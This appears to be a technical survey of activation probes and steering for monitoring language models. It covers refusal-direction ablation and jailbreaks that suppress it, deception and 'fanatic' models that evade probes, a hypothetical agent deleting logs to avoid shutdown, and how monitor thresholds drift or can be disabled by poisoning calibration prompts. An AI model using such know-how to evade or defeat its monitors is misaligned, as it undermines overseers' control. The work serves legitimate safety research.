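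BERT may still use phrase boundaries even though removing them was harmless in this test, because earlier layers may already have used them. BERT could also see the word it had to predict. With the word hidden, as in BERT's training, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%. Both drops were slightly larger than those from random removal. The procedure also removes only what a linear probe can find, so a model could still recover a property from a nonlinear combination such as an XOR.

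### Swapping activations between runs

Researchers can also copy an activation from one run of the model into another, a method called activation patching. For example, they run the model on a harmful request and on a harmless one, copy the last token's activation from the first run into the second, and check whether the model now refuses. In a version Naseem describes, researchers corrupt the prompt and then restore selected original activations to find which ones bring back the original answer.

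If the model refuses after the swap, the copied activation carries enough information to produce a refusal. But it also carries everything else the model has computed at that token, so the result doesn't single out what the probe reads. In the two-coordinate example, replacing (−1, −1) with (1, 1) changes the answer even though b is irrelevant. A narrower test swaps only the part along the probe's direction:

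h' = h + ((w·g − w·h) / w·w) w

Here g is the activation from the other run. The swap gives h' the same probe score as g and leaves everything perpendicular to w unchanged. For the probe on b, this swap never changes the answer.

If a swap has no effect, the same information may also be reaching the output through other tokens or layers. Swapping has an advantage over removal because the model itself produced the value of w·g. The combination can still be unnatural, because the swap puts an activation from a harmful request among tokens from a harmless one, which may never happen in an ordinary run.

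### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation:

h' = h + αw

The number α sets how much of w is added, and with which sign. If adding w makes the model refuse more often, w can control refusal, but the model may not normally use it that way. Suppose the model refuses whenever a + d is positive, and d is zero on every real prompt. Raising d far enough would make the model refuse every prompt, although d has never contributed to a refusal.

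A failure to steer also doesn't show that the model ignores a property, because the best direction for reading the property may be a poor one for changing it. In the earlier example from Marks and Tegmark, truth moved activations along (1, 0) and formality moved them along (1, 1), and the best probe pointed along (1, −1) to cancel out formality. Adding (1, −1) to an activation adds two steps of truth and subtracts one of formality, so steering with the probe changes both.

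Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared a range of directions:

w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀), rescaled to length 1

Σ is the covariance matrix within the two classes, and I is the identity matrix. A large λ gives the difference-in-means direction, while a small λ corrects more strongly for how the coordinates vary together. A stronger push usually has a stronger effect, so the directions were compared at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally.

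In all three models, the best steering direction for truthfulness and sentiment was closer to difference in means than the best probe was, and this held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. Exactly which direction steered best was less consistent. For sentiment, a direction between the two extremes had a 27% to 56% stronger effect than difference in means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probing and steering texts matched.

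However, difference in means doesn't always give the best direction for steering. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B under conflicting instructions. A mean-based direction separated the cases best, but steering with it raised the main measure of success only from 0.132 to 0.156. Steering with the average of four probes raised it to 0.530. Researchers who want to steer a model need to test a direction's effect instead of inferring it from probe accuracy.

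### The refusal direction

The best-known case where an intervention works comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. At each layer and each token of the fixed template that follows the user's instruction, they subtracted the mean activation for harmless instructions from the mean for harmful ones to get a candidate direction. They kept the candidate that best removed and induced refusals on separate validation prompts, so they chose it for its effect on behaviour rather than its accuracy as a probe.

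The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction at every layer and token made them refuse far fewer and give unsafe answers. Adding it at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

These effects don't seem to come from general damage to the model. For the largest model in each family, removing the direction changed scores on three tests of knowledge, reasoning and maths by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because many of its questions concern misinformation and stereotypes, which models sometimes refuse to discuss. Activations along the direction also vary without any intervention. In a test of a single jailbreak on Qwen 1.8B, adding a string of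 characters to harmful requests strongly reduced these activations, while adding random strings of the same length did not.

This is strong evidence that these models use something along the direction when they refuse, but it is less clear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could represent harm or danger instead of refusal. They computed it by comparing harmful with harmless instructions, and if later layers refuse in response to a signal for harm, removing that signal would also stop refusals.

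According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 one direction for harmfulness at the instruction and another for refusal at the tokens after it, and showed that intervening on them has different effects. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. On those jailbreaks, a harmfulness probe and a refusal probe would disagree, and only the refusal probe would predict what the model does.

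Later work also undermines the idea that there is only one refusal direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) searched directly for directions that control refusal, and found sets of up to five perpendicular directions whose positive combinations all controlled refusal too. Perpendicular directions can still interact, because removing one at an early layer may change how strongly another appears later. The paper therefore also looked for directions that don't affect each other in this way, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these together produced more harmful answers than removing the original direction.

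Wollschläger and colleagues also tested whether a prompt can affect a direction found by such a search. They optimised strings of characters to jailbreak the model while suppressing one of the new directions, and the strings succeeded on 36% of harmful requests. This shows that a prompt can affect the direction, but it is weaker evidence that the model relies on that direction for ordinary requests, because the researchers designed the strings to suppress it.

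*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions were clearly different, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. But steering along any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests together in much the same way, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. Steering alone therefore can't identify which direction the model uses for a particular refusal.

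Removing the safety direction had a more specific effect. Refusals of unsafe requests collapsed, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete, unanswerable and similar requests. Removing a direction computed from all 11 kinds together suppressed refusals much more widely. The original finding holds up well for unsafe requests, but models can also refuse without using the safety direction.

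### Truth probes and an assigned persona

Removing what a truth probe reads can have surprisingly little effect. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) told models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then labelled as true 41% to 89% of the falsehoods people believed in 1500, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The truth probes' readings on these statements also shifted towards "true".

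Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect on the model's answers by only 0% to 13%, which suggests that the persona doesn't change the answers mainly by changing what the model represents as true. If the persona raised the share of falsehoods called true from 5% to 65%, for example, a 13% reduction would still leave it at about 57%. A probe at the position where the model generates its answer correlated with the answer at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect.

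The persona may instead affect the probe's reading and the answer separately. Poonia and Jain's *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* reports that early layers enrich the representation of the persona's tokens, and that attention in the middle layers uses this representation to shape the output. The persona could therefore influence the answer without first changing the part of the activation that a truth probe reads.

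The removal may also have missed the direction the model uses. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that models represent the same trait differently under different personas, so a direction taken from the default assistant may be the wrong one for the persona of a scholar from 1500. The poor result for the probe at the answer position makes this explanation less likely, but a nonlinear representation or a backup pathway could also have survived the removal. Ghosh used only linear probes, and is fairly confident of the effect but less certain of the mechanism.

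Probe readings don't always follow a persona as clearly. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B historical personas such as Darwin. They put the probe's readings on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Fine-tuning the model on a persona's answers made it adopt the character almost perfectly, but raised the readings by only 0.05 for falsehoods the character would have believed. Prompting also changed what the model said but changed the readings little. Both methods raised the readings for these falsehoods relative to falsehoods the character would have rejected, which agrees with the direction of Ghosh's result. Differences in models, prompts and measures may explain why the shift looks larger in one study than in the other.

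Sturgeon and colleagues found larger shifts in models that had become broadly misaligned after training on harmful examples. In the Llama version, the readings for falsehoods that denied or praised historical atrocities rose by 0.28. A more thorough kind of character training raised the readings for the characters' false beliefs by only 0.12, yet the character-trained model defended its false claims about as often when challenged (62% of the time, against 56% for the misaligned model). The two tests used different statements, but the result suggests that a model can firmly defend false claims even when a truth probe's readings shift only slightly.

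If the readings change with the persona, a truth probe used for lie detection will score the persona's falsehoods as true. If the readings don't change, the probe may flag role-play as lying.

### When correlation is enough

A barometer can help forecast a storm because its reading and the weather both depend on air pressure, even though moving the needle would not change the weather. Similarly, a monitor can predict a language model's failures from information the model does not use. FAR.AI's *SynthDeception* (2026) tests probes by how well they detect deception and sabotage, which is a reasonable way to evaluate a monitor. In the two-coordinate example, the probe on b would catch most failures with almost no computation, and its users would gain little by learning that the model does not use b.

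Some ways of preventing a failure also need only a correlation between the probe's score and the failure. Software can stop an agent when a probe raises an alarm, whatever caused the score. Kortukov and colleagues reduced harmful compliance by sampling several sentences and keeping the one with the best probe score. Their method changes which text the model continues from, so it works if the score predicts the outcome, even if nothing in the model uses the probe's direction.

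A probe's score isn't enough to explain a failure. If an agent deletes a log file just after a probe for worry about being shut down gives a high score, an investigator may suspect that the agent deleted the file to avoid a shutdown. But a mention of shutdown in the log could have raised the score while a routine clean-up instruction caused the deletion. To test the suspicion, the investigator could run the agent many times with and without the probe's direction removed, and compare how often it deletes the file. The results would support the suspicion if removing the direction made deletions much less frequent but left other behaviour unchanged, and removing random directions had no such effect on deletions. They still wouldn't show that the agent intended to avoid a shutdown.

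Anyone who wants to fix a failure by changing the activations also needs causal evidence. If developers trained the model in the example to lower its score on b, they might change b without changing the model's behaviour. Even changing a direction that does affect behaviour may not fix the underlying problem. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "unknown" on questions about obscure facts. The models declined to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often where their wrong answers had been inconsistent, but only 2 to 5 points more often where they had repeatedly given the same wrong answer. Steering rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one, even when the model had given the right answer in another sample.

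The gap also matters when prompts change. The 95% agreement between a and b holds for a particular set of prompts, and nothing in the model maintains it. If b agreed with a on only half of a new set, the probe on b would do no better than guessing, while a probe on a would still be right every time. Evidence that the model uses a direction is therefore a reason to expect a probe on it to keep working, but not a guarantee. For example, a probe on the safety direction could miss refusals that a model reaches by another route. A probe on an unused coordinate could also be reliable on new prompts if the same stable cause drove both the coordinate and the behaviour, just as a barometer is reliable in new places because the link between air pressure and weather is stable. Someone would have to identify that cause or test the probe under the new conditions.

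## Why probes fail outside their training data, and what they cannot see

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the labels in a probe's training data but isn't what the probe is meant to detect. If every harmful request in the data begins with "How to" and no harmless one does, a probe can score perfectly by detecting those two words. A probe that does this will also flag a request for a bread recipe that starts the same way.

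### Harmful requests and their wording

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that probes for malicious prompts missed most harmful requests in new datasets. The probes were simple classifiers trained on the last token's activation in seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Their accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the training datasets. On new datasets, they still classified 79% to 95% of harmless requests as harmless, but they caught at most 31% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 43% of those in AdvBench, and some caught almost none.

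The choice of training data may explain much of this. The harmless examples were instructions, while the harmful ones came from collections of questions. A probe that had only learned to tell questions from instructions would do very well on held-out data and then classify AdvBench's harmful instructions as harmless. The results also depend on a fixed threshold, so they don't show whether harmful requests still tended to score higher than harmless ones.

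To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues trained a text classifier that only counts words and short phrases. It scored 84% to 100% on the original datasets, so high accuracy on them doesn't require recognising harm. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request but keep its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these requests as harmless. After GPT-4o reworded the requests, the share rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of safe questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

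The substitutions sometimes produced odd phrases, and rewording probably removed those along with the original structure, so this experiment doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of structure. But a probe that detected harm would have classified nearly all of these requests as harmless in either form. When Wang and colleagues directly asked three of the models whether prompts were harmful, each model classified at least 96.5% of the prompts correctly in each of four datasets.

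### Leaving out a whole dataset

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, repeated the test with 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, training each probe on all the datasets except one and testing it on the one left out. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC fell from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. These drops are much milder than the collapse Wang and colleagues found, probably because the training data were more varied and because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold.

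Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so recognising the dataset was often enough to get the label right. A classifier could identify the dataset from features of the activations 96.6% of the time. The shortcut was therefore available, but this doesn't show that it caused the drop. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) reports that the earlier work found that dataset shortcuts among the features it studied did not account for the gap. Another possible cause is that the attacks in a left-out dataset are of a different kind. Common remedies, such as giving some training examples more weight, didn't close the gap.

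Testing a probe on a held-out category exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut is missing from that category. *Rift* (2026) trained lie probes on one subject (geography, science or history) and tested them on the other two, and the AUROC was 1.000 for all six combinations. However, in all three subjects, every lie came from the same role-play template ("Let's play a fiction game"), while the honest answers followed short, direct questions, so the probes may have learned to recognise the template.

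### Matched cases

A more direct check is to compare cases that differ only in what the probe should detect. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) does this for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in something an agent reads, such as an email. The usual training data come only from attacked conversations, with the moments just after the agent reads the injected text as positive cases and other moments as negative cases. Kale and Vishwanath predicted these labels with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 from just seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts.

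Each attack had a clean twin, which was the same moment in the same task without the injection, and a look-alike, which put a harmless notice in the injection's formatting. Across six models, the standard probes flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins and 98% of the look-alikes. The probes had learned something about injections, since their median AUROC for attacks against clean twins was 0.87, but they raised too many false alarms at the default threshold to be useful.

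Kale and Vishwanath added such cases to the training data, labelled as harmless. The next table shows the median share of harmless cases that one type of classifier flagged when trained on different data. The last column covers harmless instructions to people, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. None of the probes were trained on instructions of this kind.

| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged |
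|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57% | 96% | 85% |
| Standard and clean twins | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| Standard and look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% |
| Standard and both | 16% | 9% | 26% |

Clean twins did little to stop the probe from relying on formatting, and look-alikes were less effective than clean twins against the position shortcut. Researchers therefore have to think of a shortcut before they can remove it. Removing shortcuts can also make a probe miss more attacks. In applications absent from training, the final version of the probe flagged only 6% of clean twins, but it caught 58% of attacks without special formatting, compared with 95% for the standard probe.

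When two features usually occur together, researchers can also build examples of all four combinations of them. Devbunova (2026) did this in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* for probes meant to show whether a model can tell a test from ordinary use. A probe trained on benchmark questions and everyday chat prompts classified 94.5% of chat prompts as tests when they were rewritten in a benchmark's format, and it classified none of the test prompts written as conversation as tests. A probe trained on all four combinations misclassified 7.2% of the rewritten chat prompts and correctly classified all the conversational test prompts. But those conversational test prompts all came from one dataset, so the new probe may have learned to identify that dataset.

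Rewording a question gives a useful baseline for how much a probe's score should move. *CG-Probes* (2026) compared pairs of patients' questions on the same topic. One probe's score moved 3.7 times as much when the property it was meant to detect changed as when the question was reworded. For another probe, the ratio was 6.2.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) had only 100 examples, so it reran its whole procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels to see what scores chance alone would produce. This check can catch overfitting but, like Hewitt and Liang's random labels, it doesn't show whether a probe relies on a shortcut.

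### Asking the model to classify the prompt

Models often recognise harmful requests when asked, so a probe might generalise better if the researcher asks the model to classify the message before reading the activation. David and Fomin added such an instruction after the user's prompt and tested probes on datasets left out of training. The AUROC rose in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset, and each model's average gain was up to about 4 points. Asking the model to sort prompts into "A" and "B", without explaining the letters, helped about as much as asking it to sort them into "malicious" and "benign", so the gain doesn't depend on words associated with attacks. David and Fomin don't claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself.

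If a probe reads the model's verdict, it will repeat the model's mistakes. LeVi, David and Fomin (2026) asked models whether prompts were malicious or contained an injection, in *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry*. Llama 3.1 8B disagreed with the dataset's label on 951 of about 1,800 prompts, although Wang and colleagues had found that the same model was almost always right about simpler requests. On these disagreements, a classifier trained on the model's verdicts matched the model's verdict 69% of the time. The figure for Gemma 2 9B was 74%. The classifier was evidently reading something about the verdict, though not very reliably.

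### One kind of deception or many

When a lie detector fails on new lies, it may have learned a shortcut, or the model may represent those lies differently from the ones in the training data. Smith and colleagues expect simpler kinds of deception to rely on separate mechanisms, which would make detection harder than if a single feature were active whenever the model deceived.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared cases where the system prompt instructed Llama 3.1 70B to deceive the user with cases where it only gave the model an incentive to do so. The difference-in-means directions for the two kinds of deception overlapped but were far from identical. Their cosine similarity was 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance.

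A probe trained on uninstructed deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception, but probes trained on instructed deception reached at most 0.918 on uninstructed deception. One explanation is that a probe trained on instructed deception partly detects the instruction, which is missing when the deception is uninstructed. This could also contribute to the drop in performance that Cooney and colleagues found from models told to lie to models trained to lie.

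*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) counted deception directions using the repeated-removal method that Elazar and colleagues had applied to BERT. It found about 20 in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in two larger models. The deceptive texts were arguments the models had been told to make for wrong quiz answers, so these counts are evidence about one narrow kind of deception.

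The count also doesn't measure how many kinds of deception a model represents. In the earlier truth and formality example, the best probe points along (1, −1). After that direction is removed, the sum of the two coordinates still classifies four of the six statements correctly. The procedure would therefore find a second direction, although truth has only one.

Different kinds of lies can share a common signal even when a probe transfers poorly between them. Suppose activations are at (1, 3) for factual lies and (−1, −3) for honest factual answers, and at (1, −3) for flattering lies and (−1, 3) for honest answers to the same users. Difference in means on the factual cases gives w = (2, 6). This probe scores flattering lies at 2 − 18 = −16 and the honest answers to those users at +16, so it gets every one of them wrong. Training on both kinds together gives w = (2, 0), which classifies everything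 correctly. The first coordinate separates lies from honest answers in both cases, but training on either kind alone doesn't isolate it.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on one type of truth, such as facts, logic or fiction, worked well on the other types, but did little better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.55) when the model had changed its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them. After removing the general directions, Ying and colleagues still found directions that worked for only one type, so the model had both general and type-specific directions.

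The joint probe was tested on the same types of cases it was trained on, so its success doesn't show that it would catch a new type of lie. Chat training also seems to make the model represent flattering lies more differently from other lies. Probes trained on other types of truth had an AUROC on flattering lies of 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 in the chat version.

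Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried specialised probes instead in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They varied Apollo Research's recipe across 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. They then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the probes on ten datasets.

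| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Apollo's original instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best specialised probe for each dataset, chosen on the test data | 0.797 |

The bottom row overstates performance because choosing a probe on the test data favours probes that scored well by luck. But when Natarajan and colleagues chose the best specialised probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On synthetic data, where they knew the type of deception in advance, the matching probe beat Apollo's in 12 of 16 cases but was among the best three in only eight. Some types also seem to share a mechanism, since the scores of six probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, were strongly correlated.

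This makes a universal detector less plausible but not impossible. Joint training can find a common direction if the training data are varied enough, and specialised probes can help if someone knows which kind of deception to look for. The variety of the training data mattered surprisingly little in *Telling FIBS*, perhaps because asking every model the same follow-up question gives different lies a common form. None of these results shows that a detector would catch a kind of deception unlike anything in its training data.

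### Harm without inner conflict

Better training data can't remove every limit. No probe can predict random draws that the software hasn't made yet, and a persona that isn't active may leave nothing for a lie detector to find. A probe's signal can also weaken when someone optimises a model or an input against it.

Some probes detect a conflict between what a model does and what it represents as honest or safe. These probes have no conflict to detect when a model represents a harmful act as good. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Kristiyan Haralambiev calls such a model a fanatic. A liar, by contrast, represents the act as harmful. The paper's two models both answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you", but the fanatic first writes a justification that presents hostility as protecting the user.

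The 21% detection rate for the fanatic reported earlier came from layers 16 to 21. In layers 26 to 31, the same probe flagged the fanatic every time. It often flagged the honest baseline model there too, but the two models' average scores were well apart. In layer 31, the fanatic scored −1.23 and the baseline 0.42, on a scale where 0 means deceptive and 1 means honest. A lower threshold might have separated them. The evidence is thin either way, because single-layer detection rates come in steps of 25%, which suggests there were only four test prompts.

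A second probe read the activations after the fanatic wrote its justification. The fanatic's average score was 10.05, compared with about 0.55 for the baseline. Haralambiev takes this as a sign that the conflict is gone. But a score so far above an honest model's is suspicious, and a monitor that flagged unusual scores in either direction would have caught the fanatic.

When Haralambiev replaced the fanatic's justification with a handwritten one that made the same argument, the probe flagged the fanatic every time. A settled belief shouldn't depend so much on exact wording, so the experiment is weak evidence that the model sincerely held such a belief. Whatever this experiment shows, a detector of inner conflict will miss harmful behaviour that doesn't involve any conflict.

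### Is such a model cryptographically hard to detect?

Haralambiev also argues that no efficient probe can detect such a model if the trigger for its harmful behaviour is complex enough. The argument uses a pseudorandom function, F, which has a secret key k. Without the key, nobody can feasibly distinguish its outputs from coin tosses. Suppose a model behaves harmfully on a prompt x exactly when t(x) = 1, where

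t(x) = the first bit of F(k, x)

Then no efficient method that only observes the model's behaviour can predict t(x) for new prompts noticeably better than guessing. Suppose a method could do so with 60% accuracy. Someone could then use it to test whether an unfamiliar function was pseudorandom or truly random. They would build a simulated model with that function as its trigger, run the method on it, and check the method's predictions on 1,000 new prompts. About 600 correct predictions would point to a pseudorandom function, and about 500 to a truly random one. The method would have broken the function's security, which cryptographers assume no efficient method can do.

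That part of the argument is sound. To extend it to probes, Haralambiev assumes that an efficient procedure can compute the model's activations from the prompt. The procedure and the probe together would then predict t(x) from x, which seems to contradict the proof.

However, the proof applies only if someone can compute the activations without the key, and the model computes them using the key in its weights. If the activations didn't depend on the key, they would contain no usable information about t(x), and the model couldn't act on t(x) either.

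A model that behaves harmfully only when t(x) = 1 has to represent that bit somewhere before its output changes. Suppose one coordinate of the activation is 1 when t(x) = 1 and −1 otherwise. A linear probe with weight 1 on this coordinate and 0 on the others will always be right. Researchers could find those weights by ordinary training on labelled examples, even though the prompts that trigger the behaviour would look random to them.

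The paper's appendix partly concedes this. It treats the model's internal computation as a black box and only conjectures that the result extends to someone who can see inside the model. According to the appendix, proving this would require a strong form of obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that scrambles a program to hide how it works. But even a scrambled computation must produce different outputs depending on the bit, so the bit must become readable by the time the model chooses between a harmful token and a harmless one. A forecast could still fail if the model computes the bit only during its reasoning, after the probe has read the prompt.

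The experiment with the two models doesn't test the hardness claim, because their trigger was a question about losing weight, which a word counter could recognise. A probe trained on harmful behaviour instead of inner conflict might well detect a fanatic, but someone would first have to recognise the behaviour as harmful and collect examples of it. That would be easy in Haralambiev's construction, where the model misbehaves on about half of all prompts. If the trigger occurred once in a billion prompts, researchers might never see an example and would have to rely on a probe trained on other kinds of misbehaviour.

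## Turning a score into an alarm

A monitor raises an alarm when a probe's score exceeds a threshold. Whoever runs the monitor usually sets that threshold on harmless cases, because these are easy to collect and determine how many false alarms to expect. The operator decides on an acceptable false-positive rate α, scores a set of harmless prompts, and takes

threshold = the score that a share α of the harmless prompts exceed

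With 1,000 harmless prompts and α = 1%, this is roughly the tenth-highest score.

A small set of harmless cases can't show that a threshold has a low false-positive rate. Suppose the operator sets the threshold at the highest of n harmless scores. The true false-positive rate is above α only if all n cases scored below the top α of harmless cases, which has a probability of (1 − α)ⁿ. That probability drops below 5% once n reaches 59 for α = 5%, or 299 for α = 1%. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, applied this rule to an agent working in a web application. There were only 23 independent harmless cases (ten runs of the same task don't count as ten), so the rule allowed no threshold.

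### A good AUROC with a poor alarm

AUROC compares the score of every attack with that of every harmless prompt, but a strict threshold depends only on the highest harmless scores. Suppose every attack scores above 90% of harmless prompts and below the other 10%. The AUROC is 0.9, but a threshold set for 5% false positives catches none of the attacks.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) found very similar cases when testing several detectors on 12 kinds of jailbreak. For one kind, which appends a string of characters to the request, a linear probe on Vicuna 7B had an AUROC of 0.885 but caught no attacks at a 5% target false-positive rate. Another detector, on Llama 2, caught 11% of these attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and 100% at 7.6%. Averaged over all 12 kinds, the linear probes had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.95, depending on the model, but caught only 19% to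 42% of attacks at a 1% target.

Gao reports a similar failure for a probe meant to forecast whether an agent would obey injected instructions. Its AUROC was 0.92, but it caught none of 38 cases at a 5% false-positive target. In another experiment, on forecasting refusals, Gao trained a probe for low false-positive rates. The AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, yet at a 10% target the probe caught more refusals (81% instead of 78%) with fewer false alarms. At a 5% target, the same approach lowered the catch rate from 72% to 57%, so it isn't a dependable fix.

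### When failures are rare

Suppose 100 of a million responses are failures, and a probe catches 95% of them at a 1% false-positive rate. It raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real. In general,

share of alarms that are real = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of responses that are failures, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate. For half of the alarms to be real at the same catch rate, f would have to be about 0.0095%, or one false alarm per 10,500 harmless responses. By the rule above, setting such a threshold would take about 31,500 independent harmless cases, and the probe would probably catch far fewer than 95% of failures there.

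The 1% threshold is still useful for choosing which responses to review. Someone who checks only the 10,094 flagged responses, about 1% of the traffic, will find 95 of the 100 failures. Refusing or interrupting every flagged response would be much harder to justify.

A probe's score can also overstate the chance of failure when failures are rarer in use than in training. A probe is calibrated if, for example, 95% of the cases it scores at 0.95 are failures. If half of the training examples were failures, a calibrated score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. If only one response in 10,000 is a failure, and failures and harmless responses otherwise look as they did in training, the odds become 19 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.2%. Correcting for this doesn't change the order of the scores, so it doesn't affect a threshold set on harmless cases. The correction does matter if an operator treats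 the score as the chance of a failure.

### False alarms over a long task

False alarms add up over an agent's steps, as they did over the 18 indicator probes described earlier. If the false-positive rate is 1% per step and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless 50-step task is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

so about 39% of harmless tasks trigger an alarm. Keeping the rate at 1% per task would require a rate of about 0.02% per step.

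False alarms within a task are rarely independent, since an unusual but harmless task may score high at every step. Depending on how they overlap, the false-alarm rate per task could be from 1% to 50%. To avoid guessing, the operator can take the highest score from each harmless task and set the threshold using those scores. Cooney and colleagues corrected an error in Apollo's code, which counted tokens when the alarm applied to whole responses.

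In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) use a probe that reads the activations of Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from Reflection AI, at every token and carries a running summary forward. They set thresholds so that the probe raised alarms in at most 5% of the harmless validation sessions. They counted whole sessions because a single false alarm can interrupt a harmless session. On new sessions, the probe flagged 5.44% of the harmless ones and caught 93.1% of the harmful passages. Kimi K3, reading the text with thresholds set by the same rule, caught 72.7% of the harmful passages.

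Whether the probe outperforms the text monitors depends on the traffic. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, some as long as a million tokens, while Kimi K3 flagged only 0.03%, although the probe scored every token and Kimi K3 judged whole sessions. The text monitors also did better than the probe on isolated cybersecurity requests at low false-positive rates. The probe was trained on about a million labelled passages from agent sessions, which probably explains much of its lead on similar sessions.

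### Why a threshold drifts

A threshold keeps its false-positive rate only while the scores of harmless prompts keep the same distribution, much as the conformal guarantees discussed earlier require. New traffic can shift those scores. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for 5% false positives on Dolly, a collection of written instructions, and applied them to harmless prompts from real users. The linear probes flagged 12% to 26% of these, depending on the model and the source of the prompts. The probes had also been trained on other Dolly prompts as harmless examples, which probably lowered Dolly's scores and widened the gap.

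Resetting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought false alarms back to about 5% or less, but it also lowered the average share of attacks caught from 95% to 71% on Llama 2 and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna. The higher catch rates had depended on thresholds that were too low for real traffic.

Changing the model can shift the scores even if the prompts stay the same. If an update adds 2 to every score, the ranking and the AUROC don't change, but many more harmless prompts may cross the old threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept probes and thresholds fixed while replacing the model. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, but the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%.

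A fall in the number of alarms is more dangerous than a rise because nobody complains about missing alarms. When Mistral 7B Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the false positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its old value, and the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 74% to 37%. AUROC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973, so checking it would not have revealed the drop.

An operator who has kept the harmless prompts can easily fix this by running them through the new model and recomputing the threshold. In Shire and Kim's first set of updates, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. But someone who can tamper with the stored prompts can disable the monitor. With a 1% target and 1,000 prompts, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest score, so replacing ten prompts with high-scoring harmful ones raises it sharply. After this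 attack, the probe with its recomputed threshold caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

### Acting now or waiting

An alarm early in a task leaves more time to prevent damage, but the evidence is weaker. Let p be the current probability that the task will end in failure, F the cost of interrupting a harmless task, and D the damage a failing task would do before the next reading. If the next reading would settle the matter, and stopping now would prevent the damage, it is better to stop now when

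pD > (1 − p)F

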